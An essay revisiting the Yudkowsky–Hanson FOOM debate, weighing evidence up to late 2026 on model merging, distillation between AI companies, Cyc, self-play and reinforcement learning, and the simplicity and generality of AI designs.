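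Merging related models has since become routine engineering. Raffel and colleagues give the example of Command A, a model supporting 23 languages that Cohere made by merging specialised versions. They also describe INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion weights, trained on computers on three continents that thirty independent providers contributed. These computers trained separate copies of the model and merged them from time to time. *Model Merging* (2026), a separate, later work, notes that developers now fine-tune existing models far more often than they train new ones from scratch. This answers Yudkowsky's 2008 question rather directly, since anyone building an AI application today can start from an existing trained model, and most people do.

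But all these merged models share a common ancestor, so they look a lot like the related AIs for which Yudkowsky allowed an exception. Even when the models are related, merging them usually produces a worse model than training one on all the tasks together. The gap grows as developers add tasks, though it is smaller for large models.

Researchers have made less progress with models that have no common ancestor. In *Model Merging via Averaged Representational Similarity*, Wang, Subramaniam and colleagues made a table for each network of how similar its internal representations of every two examples were. Reordering a network's units leaves its table unchanged, so tables from unrelated networks can be averaged. They then trained a student network to match the average table, and the student improved consistently. This method combines knowledge from networks trained separately on different data,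 but it requires further training.

Others have tried to translate one language model's internal state directly into another's. Yang and Eshraghian (2025), in *Direct Semantic Communication Between Large Language Models via Vector Translation*, trained a translator between Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. On a scale where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated, the translations scored 0.538 on average. When they blended the translated vectors into the receiving model at 30% strength, they could steer what it wrote without making its output unstable. Transfer was about twice as good in one direction as in the other. This kind of steering falls well short of giving a model knowledge it can use.

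*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) reports that transferring activations between two models of the same family failed on questions that need several steps of reasoning. The experiment covered only one pair of models and a linear translator, so it does not rule out such transfer. It suggests that researchers should train a translator on whether the receiving model can use the result, because matching the vectors closely may not be enough. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed results, with some pairs of models missing success criteria set in advance. According to the same paper, AI systems still communicate almost entirely in natural language.

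The hope for two or three years of rapid progress was therefore too optimistic about connecting language models from the inside. Yudkowsky's apple example also describes separately trained networks better than 1a3orn allowed. Two networks can use the same code and data and still store what they learn in incompatible forms. But Yudkowsky overestimated how hard this would be to get around. He thought it would take "an immense amount of work" just to set up a language in which two AIs could exchange facts (p. 279), whereas language models already had one because they learned to write from human text.

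### Copying between companies

Distillation exploits this common language, and companies now use it on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that one distillation case involved the Fable or Mythos class of models, which are Anthropic's strongest.

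Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in a joint advisory in September 2026. They named six Chinese companies and said distillation was the core of the companies' AI development and made it much faster and cheaper. Their account of DeepSeek needs some caution, because they date its R1 model to early 2025 but list GPT-5, which came out months later, among the American models used to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 could only have helped with later versions. The number of exchanges also measures how much text the companies collected, not how much their models learned from it.

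Whether training on another model's outputs counts as exchanging cognitive content depends on the definition. The sceptical commenter excluded it, and Yudkowsky would have had grounds to do the same, because a student model has to work out the lessons for itself from a file of Claude's answers, as it would from a database of a champion's chess games. Yudkowsky had even predicted that with cheap computing it would be easier to share data and repeat the learning. But how an ability travels hardly matters to the question of local growth, since a rival that can acquire much of the leader's skill in a fraction of the time has not been left behind the way chimpanzees were.

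Yudkowsky was largely right that separately trained AI systems cannot simply exchange what they have learned, but Hanson was right that this would not confine abilities to one project. Hanson's point matters more for FOOM, so 1a3orn's verdict is defensible, though the question was closer than the post suggests.

The leading companies are also trying to stop the copying. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) presents early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The US agencies advise companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. Hanson had imagined firms sharing standards because it was profitable. If these defences work, abilities will spread more slowly because their owners refuse to share them, rather than because the systems are incompatible.

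### Whether improvements spread

1a3orn finds the claim about sharing improvements even easier to judge. A better transformer would help with speech, text and images, and better chips help everyone who can buy them. Researchers build on each other's work so readily that some people who worry about AI risk want all AI research kept secret.

A commenter objected that 1a3orn had tested the wrong thing. The commenter thought that when Yudkowsky wrote of an AI changing its "source code", he meant the way it solves problems, and that the learned weights play that role in today's systems. The change that training makes to one network's weights is nearly useless to another. The commenter doubted that one language model learning to reason better would help a different one.

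This reading has some merit because Yudkowsky was imagining an AI that rewrites its own mind, and a current model's skills are mostly in its weights. But he treats cognitive content, code changes and insights as separate things (p. 281), and his example of a tradeable insight was a new general algorithm. The transformer is a very good example of such an algorithm. Later evidence also counts against the doubt about reasoning. The US agencies report that MiniMax used the outputs of Claude and Gemini models to improve the reasoning and programming of its own M2 model, so such gains can pass between companies even though the weight changes themselves cannot.

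Secrecy is the better argument for Yudkowsky's view. In his 2013 sketch of an extremely local takeoff, there are few leading projects and they do not publish most of their research (p. 659). This now describes the field fairly well. Google published the transformer, but when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's architecture or training method. In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot access, and a company whose AI now leads part of its research does not need to publish what the AI finds.

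Even so, secrecy has not obviously given any one company a long lead. In October 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers. Anthropic wrote in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and OpenAI released its own refutation on 26 October. Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* how other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The companies could publish the mathematics without revealing how they had built their AIs.

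The near-tie between the companies is weaker evidence for Hanson than it looks. They may have built on the same published work, which is the kind of sharing he predicted, but they may also have made similar improvements independently. Either way, the leading company had close rivals, whereas in the most extreme version of Yudkowsky's story it would have none.

Yudkowsky's argument does not require a long lead, however. In his local scenario, the leading AI's abilities rise sharply near the end, and a lead of only seven days becomes "a technological gulf" (p. 660). He expected one project to win mainly because he thought each improvement in intelligence would make the next one much easier, and less because designs were incompatible (p. 663). If he was right about that, two companies that reach the same theorem in the same month could still end up far apart in ability.

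## Architecture, hand-written knowledge and human data

Yudkowsky thought intelligence depends mostly on architecture, so he expected each improvement to make the next one easier. In his view, a project that found a better design would learn everything faster, including how to design AIs. Hanson thought minds are powerful mainly because of how much they know, and that no single insight could supply that much knowledge. The two claims 1a3orn scores for Yudkowsky concern Hanson's alternatives to a clever new design, which were writing the knowledge down by hand and copying a brain that already has it.

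### Cyc

Hanson took his view of Cyc from its founder, Lenat. Lenat had earlier written Eurisko, a program that could revise some of its own rules but repeatedly stopped producing new ideas. He concluded that AIs learn slowly because they know so little, so people would have to enter knowledge by hand until a system knew enough to read and learn for itself. Hanson found this reasonable, praised Cyc's knowledge base for its "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" (p. 227), and expected serious AI projects to import it.

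Yudkowsky proposed testing a system by replacing all its English names with meaningless symbols and seeing what it can still do (p. 228). Cyc might record that Bob works as an engineer by linking three symbols, one each for Bob, "works as" and "engineer". If someone renames them G1, G2 and G3, Cyc draws the same conclusions as before, but no reader can tell what those conclusions are about. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well after its symbols were renamed. Yudkowsky inferred that Cyc's apparent knowledge of the world was in the minds of its readers. Hanson replied that swapping every word a person hears or speaks for a random symbol would also ruin that person's ability to converse (p. 229).

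The test looks less damning now, because language models also work with arbitrary symbols. A developer assigns each token a number, and could shuffle the numbers before training without changing what the model learns. The model has to work out how tokens relate to each other from the way people use them. A commenter on Hanson's 2008 post explained how this could happen. "G1757 is on G1759" might describe a cat on a mat or a dog on a sofa, but a statement about the shape of G1757's pupils rules out the dog, and enough such statements might leave only one sensible interpretation. Cyc never had nearly enough of them. Its roughly 30 million statements took about 2,000 person-years to write, or around eight minutes each, while a language model can train on trillions of tokens.

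Hanson made his worst prediction in the same thread, and Davis later quoted it against him. He reasoned that AIs should be able to use Cyc's database before ordinary human writing because the database is more structured than English. Language models learned from ordinary writing without needing Cyc. By 2011 Hanson had partly conceded the point, writing that Cyc might have too little content, or that Lenat might have sought the wrong content or format (p. 497).

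Yudkowsky was more right than Hanson about Cyc, though one commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* favored Hanson, arguing that language models only return an average of what people have written and that hand-designed reasoning is the slow but correct path. Lenat and Hanson were right, however, that AIs needed far more knowledge than they had in 2008, and Yudkowsky did not foresee that a machine would get it by predicting text.

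### Brain emulation and Hanson's timelines

Hanson thought ems slightly more likely than hand-coded AI to come first (p. 26), and Yudkowsky thought the reverse. 1a3orn counts AI's lead as only a small gain for Yudkowsky because both men spread their guesses over a very wide range of dates. For example, someone who gave ems a 55% chance of arriving first has little reason to be surprised that AI is ahead.

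AI's lead over brain emulation has grown since 2023. Nobody has yet run a human brain as software. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. Even a complete wiring diagram would leave out much of what an emulation needs, such as how each connection changes as the brain learns.

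Hanson's dates have fared worse than his ordering. Christiano revisited some of the oldest answers in the expert survey behind Hanson's 300-year estimate. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogy, had estimated that her field had come 5% of the way to human level in 20 years, and Murray Shanahan had estimated 10% for knowledge representation over the same period. At a constant rate, the two fields would take 400 and 200 years in total to reach human level.

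Christiano then gave a 2022 OpenAI model ten letter puzzles of the kind Mitchell used, and it got nine right. It missed the one about what z becomes if a becomes ab, answering "z b" where Christiano presumed the right answer was "z y". Ten puzzles are a small test of analogical reasoning, but if the field had really been 95% unfinished, a general text predictor should not have been able to solve its standard puzzles. The experts were measuring the progress of their own methods, which a different method then surpassed.

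### Learning without human examples

Hanson illustrated the value of human content by imagining a group of people with better brains than ours, isolated in a forest. He thought the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it has much more accumulated knowledge (p. 449). Yudkowsky argued that humans overtook other animals because of a better architecture, even though many species had existed for millions of years longer (p. 448).

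In 2017 Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go from the rules alone, was strong evidence for his side of the debate. Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations, guided by a neural network, and usually found a better move than the network would have picked alone. DeepMind trained the network to match the moves the search had chosen and to predict the winner, which improved later searches. After three days of this training, the program won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

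Yudkowsky noted that AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries, and played better as a result. He expected the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself, and answered that people had still needed centuries to learn the game. Hanson replied that this was a very small piece of evidence, because his view had always allowed for narrow tools to improve quickly without much content, and AlphaGo Zero could only play Go.

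A commenter on 1a3orn's post argued instead that AlphaGo Zero had gone through a sort of FOOM within its narrow domain without redesigning itself. An AI has to be very capable before it can do useful AI research, but self-play can begin with an untrained network. If self-play worked in broader domains, abilities could rise quickly long before any recursive self-improvement.

1a3orn argues that more complex games count against Yudkowsky, because DeepMind's StarCraft II agent and OpenAI's Dota 2 agent both needed human data to start training. This is wrong about Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that learned by playing against itself, facing its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest. It beat the world champions 2–0 and won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

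The team used human knowledge in other ways. They drew on their familiarity with the game to choose intermediate achievements to reward, such as collecting resources, and these rewards were important for successful training. Hand-written scripts set the order in which the agent bought items and learned abilities. The agent also played only 17 of the game's 117 characters. 1a3orn's claim about StarCraft II is better supported, since Berner and colleagues report that DeepMind's agent used statistics from human games during training.

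Learning without examples also took a lot of computation. The Dota 2 agent used about 6.7 × 10²² operations, nearly five times the earlier estimate for the language model GPT-J. It also needed a simulator that could run huge numbers of games at once, and a clear winner at the end of each game. With the error corrected, the evidence from games favours Yudkowsky a little more than 1a3orn thought, but only where such a simulator exists.

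1a3orn gives more weight to language models, which by 2023 were the most general AI systems and had trained on a large share of everything people have written. Their developers worried about questions such as whether 5% or 15% of the text should be computer code. Google's PaLM 2 paper credited 18 people for work on the data, more than for the architecture. 1a3orn would give a fraction of a point to Hanson if language models are a better guide to future AI than AlphaGo Zero, and perhaps to Yudkowsky if they are not.

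### From imitation to new results

One commenter in 2023 thought Hanson deserved full credit for this claim, because the systems behind the current excitement relied very heavily on imitating human experts and "mostly don't make new knowledge themselves".

Others in the thread argued about whether this limit was permanent. One compared a language model to a perfect imitator of chimpanzees, which might take superhuman skill to build but would still behave only like a chimpanzee. Another replied that a model has to learn about the things a text describes to predict the text well, and that developers would find ways to draw out abilities that ordinary imitation leaves hidden.

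The main way they found is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A developer gives a language model a problem, such as a sum with a known result or a program to write that must pass a set of tests. Nobody has to show the model how to solve it. The model makes many attempts, and a grading program marks them. In one common version, each attempt scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the developer subtracts the average score for that problem from each. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

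DeepSeek tested this in 2025 with R1-Zero, a model that went straight from ordinary pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no training on worked solutions in between. Its score on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, rose from about 16% to 71%. Another 2025 system, Absolute Zero, also generated its own programming exercises and checked the answers by running the code. This is fairly close to how AlphaGo Zero learned, except that both systems started from networks already trained on an enormous amount of human text.

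The gains have required much more compute. Between early versions of OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3, the score on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% while the compute for reinforcement learning grew about ten-thousandfold. The score rose by an average of about 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute.

The results of autumn 2026 go far beyond school competitions. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reported that an unreleased model had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduced a completely new construction.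 The Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted the same month. In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

The commenter's remark about new knowledge was fair in 2023 but is now out of date. The comparison with the chimpanzee imitator doesn't fit these results either, because no mathematician had written down the proofs for a model to copy.

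They do much less to show that human content is unimportant. The models began with human mathematics, including its definitions and open problems. A fair test of Yudkowsky's strongest position would require a comparably general AI built without human text, and nobody has built one. Mathematics also resembles Go in that a computer can check the result, in this case a finished formal proof. 1a3orn's examples of human content included calming a crying baby and running a large research team, which have no quick automatic check.

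But Hanson had treated the need for content as a reason to expect gradual progress, and this part of his argument has weakened. Civilisation took millennia to accumulate its written knowledge, and a company can now train a model on much of it in months. In 2017 Yudkowsky rightly mocked the assumption that AIs couldn't absorb such knowledge quickly. 1a3orn's decision not to judge who was right still looks reasonable given how the claim is worded, though the evidence since 2023 has shifted towards Yudkowsky.

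### Few insights, simple designs and broad abilities

Yudkowsky has claimed a bigger victory on simple architectures. In his later discussion with Richard Ngo, he said reality had turned out "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", because systems like GPT-3 were simpler and generalised more widely than he had argued in the debate. He recalled telling Hanson that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and can design cars anyway. 1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" without finding this argument, and found no other clear prediction that simple architectures would generalise well.

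The book contains three related ideas: that AI needs only a few more insights, that the finished design will be simple, and that one system will be able to do many kinds of work. None of them implies the others. For example, 1a3orn points out that a few principles are enough to steer a rocket, even though rockets are complicated machines.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed openly about how many insights separated the AI of the time from human level. Yudkowsky thought "about ten" (p. 445), and perhaps only one or two important ones (p. 450). Hanson expected thousands of small ones, as in his argument about Engelbart (p. 10). He also allowed for a few large ones, since he expected the sizes of insights to follow something like a power law (p. 144).

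How much they disagree here depends on how steeply the insights fall in size from the largest to the smallest. Suppose AI needs 1,000 insights whose contributions add up. The table shows what share of the total the ten largest would supply under three invented rules for the size of the kth-largest insight.

| Size of insight number k | Share supplied by the top ten |
|---|---|
| 1/√k | 8% |
| 1/k | 39% |
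| 1/k² | 94% |

Hanson would be right in the first case and Yudkowsky in the last, though all three are power laws.

1a3orn thinks AI progress has looked much more like Hanson's description, and cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things. A commenter objected that the transformer's central idea was very simple, and that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in compute and the engineering needed to use it. The commenter added that the first system to reach a new level usually contains many hacks, and that people later learn which ones they can drop.

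Later evidence gives the commenter some support. In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, credits three techniques with letting DeepSeek build its v3 model with a tenth of the compute of Llama 3, the next best open model. One compresses the model's record of earlier tokens, another improves how the model uses only some of its weights for each token, and the third trains it to predict several tokens ahead. Epoch AI estimates that better training techniques and data usually cut the compute needed about threefold a year, so these three ideas were worth roughly two years of normal progress. That is a large gain from three ideas, though they refined a design that thousands of people had already spent years improving.

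Predictions about simplicity of design are harder to score. GPT-3 is mostly one very large transformer, while AlphaGo combined a search procedure with separate networks for choosing moves and judging positions. 1a3orn agreed that an elegant final design would favour Yudkowsky, but disliked the word "elegant". Even a transformer with a simple design has a good deal of complexity in its weights, which are learned in training rather than designed.

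Yudkowsky better predicted how broad an AI's abilities would be. He wrote in the debate that an AI with humanlike ability in biology research would also be able to learn many other jobs, just as an economy that can make toasters can make dishwashers. In 2023, 1a3orn thought there was no good evidence on this, because AIs could not yet plan over long periods. Since then, companies have used general models for long software projects and original mathematics, without building a separate architecture for each. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented on Jotto999's post in 2022 that advanced AI looked unlikely to be assembled from different subcontractors' modules, as a fighter jet is.

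One commenter argued that deep learning itself should also count against Hanson. In the commenter's view, Hanson admired Cyc because he thought intelligence needed custom engineering for many separate skills, which implied that a simple network with a lot of compute could not work. 1a3orn replied that the post quotes the same passage about Cyc, and that the passage is partly why Yudkowsky won the claim about Cyc. 1a3orn agreed that Hanson expected skills to be harder to acquire and that this could be another point for Yudkowsky, but found the disagreement too vague to score.

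The commenter's case is stronger than this reply suggests. Davis quoted Hanson as calling it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Someone who believed that would have found GPT-4 very surprising. Yet Hanson also cited the success of massive data over elegant theories (p. 497), which fits language models well. Yudkowsky can claim little credit here, since he had been dismissive of large, simple neural networks.

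The dispute over GPT-4 produced one dated forecast. The commenter who thought its hacks would become unnecessary offered to bet that within two to three years a system with an extremely simple program would match GPT-4's performance and efficiency. That system would differ from GPT-3 by "0 to 2 concrete insights". Another reader turned this into a prediction market with a deadline at the end of 2025.

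The forecast about performance came true easily. By the end of 2024, more than twenty models had used about as much training compute as GPT-4, and DeepSeek v3 almost certainly used less. The forecast about simplicity is doubtful. DeepSeek's three techniques alone exceed the limit of two insights, without counting anything else developers had learned since GPT-3. The company also wrote specialised code to train the model efficiently on about two thousand chips, which is hard to call extremely simple.
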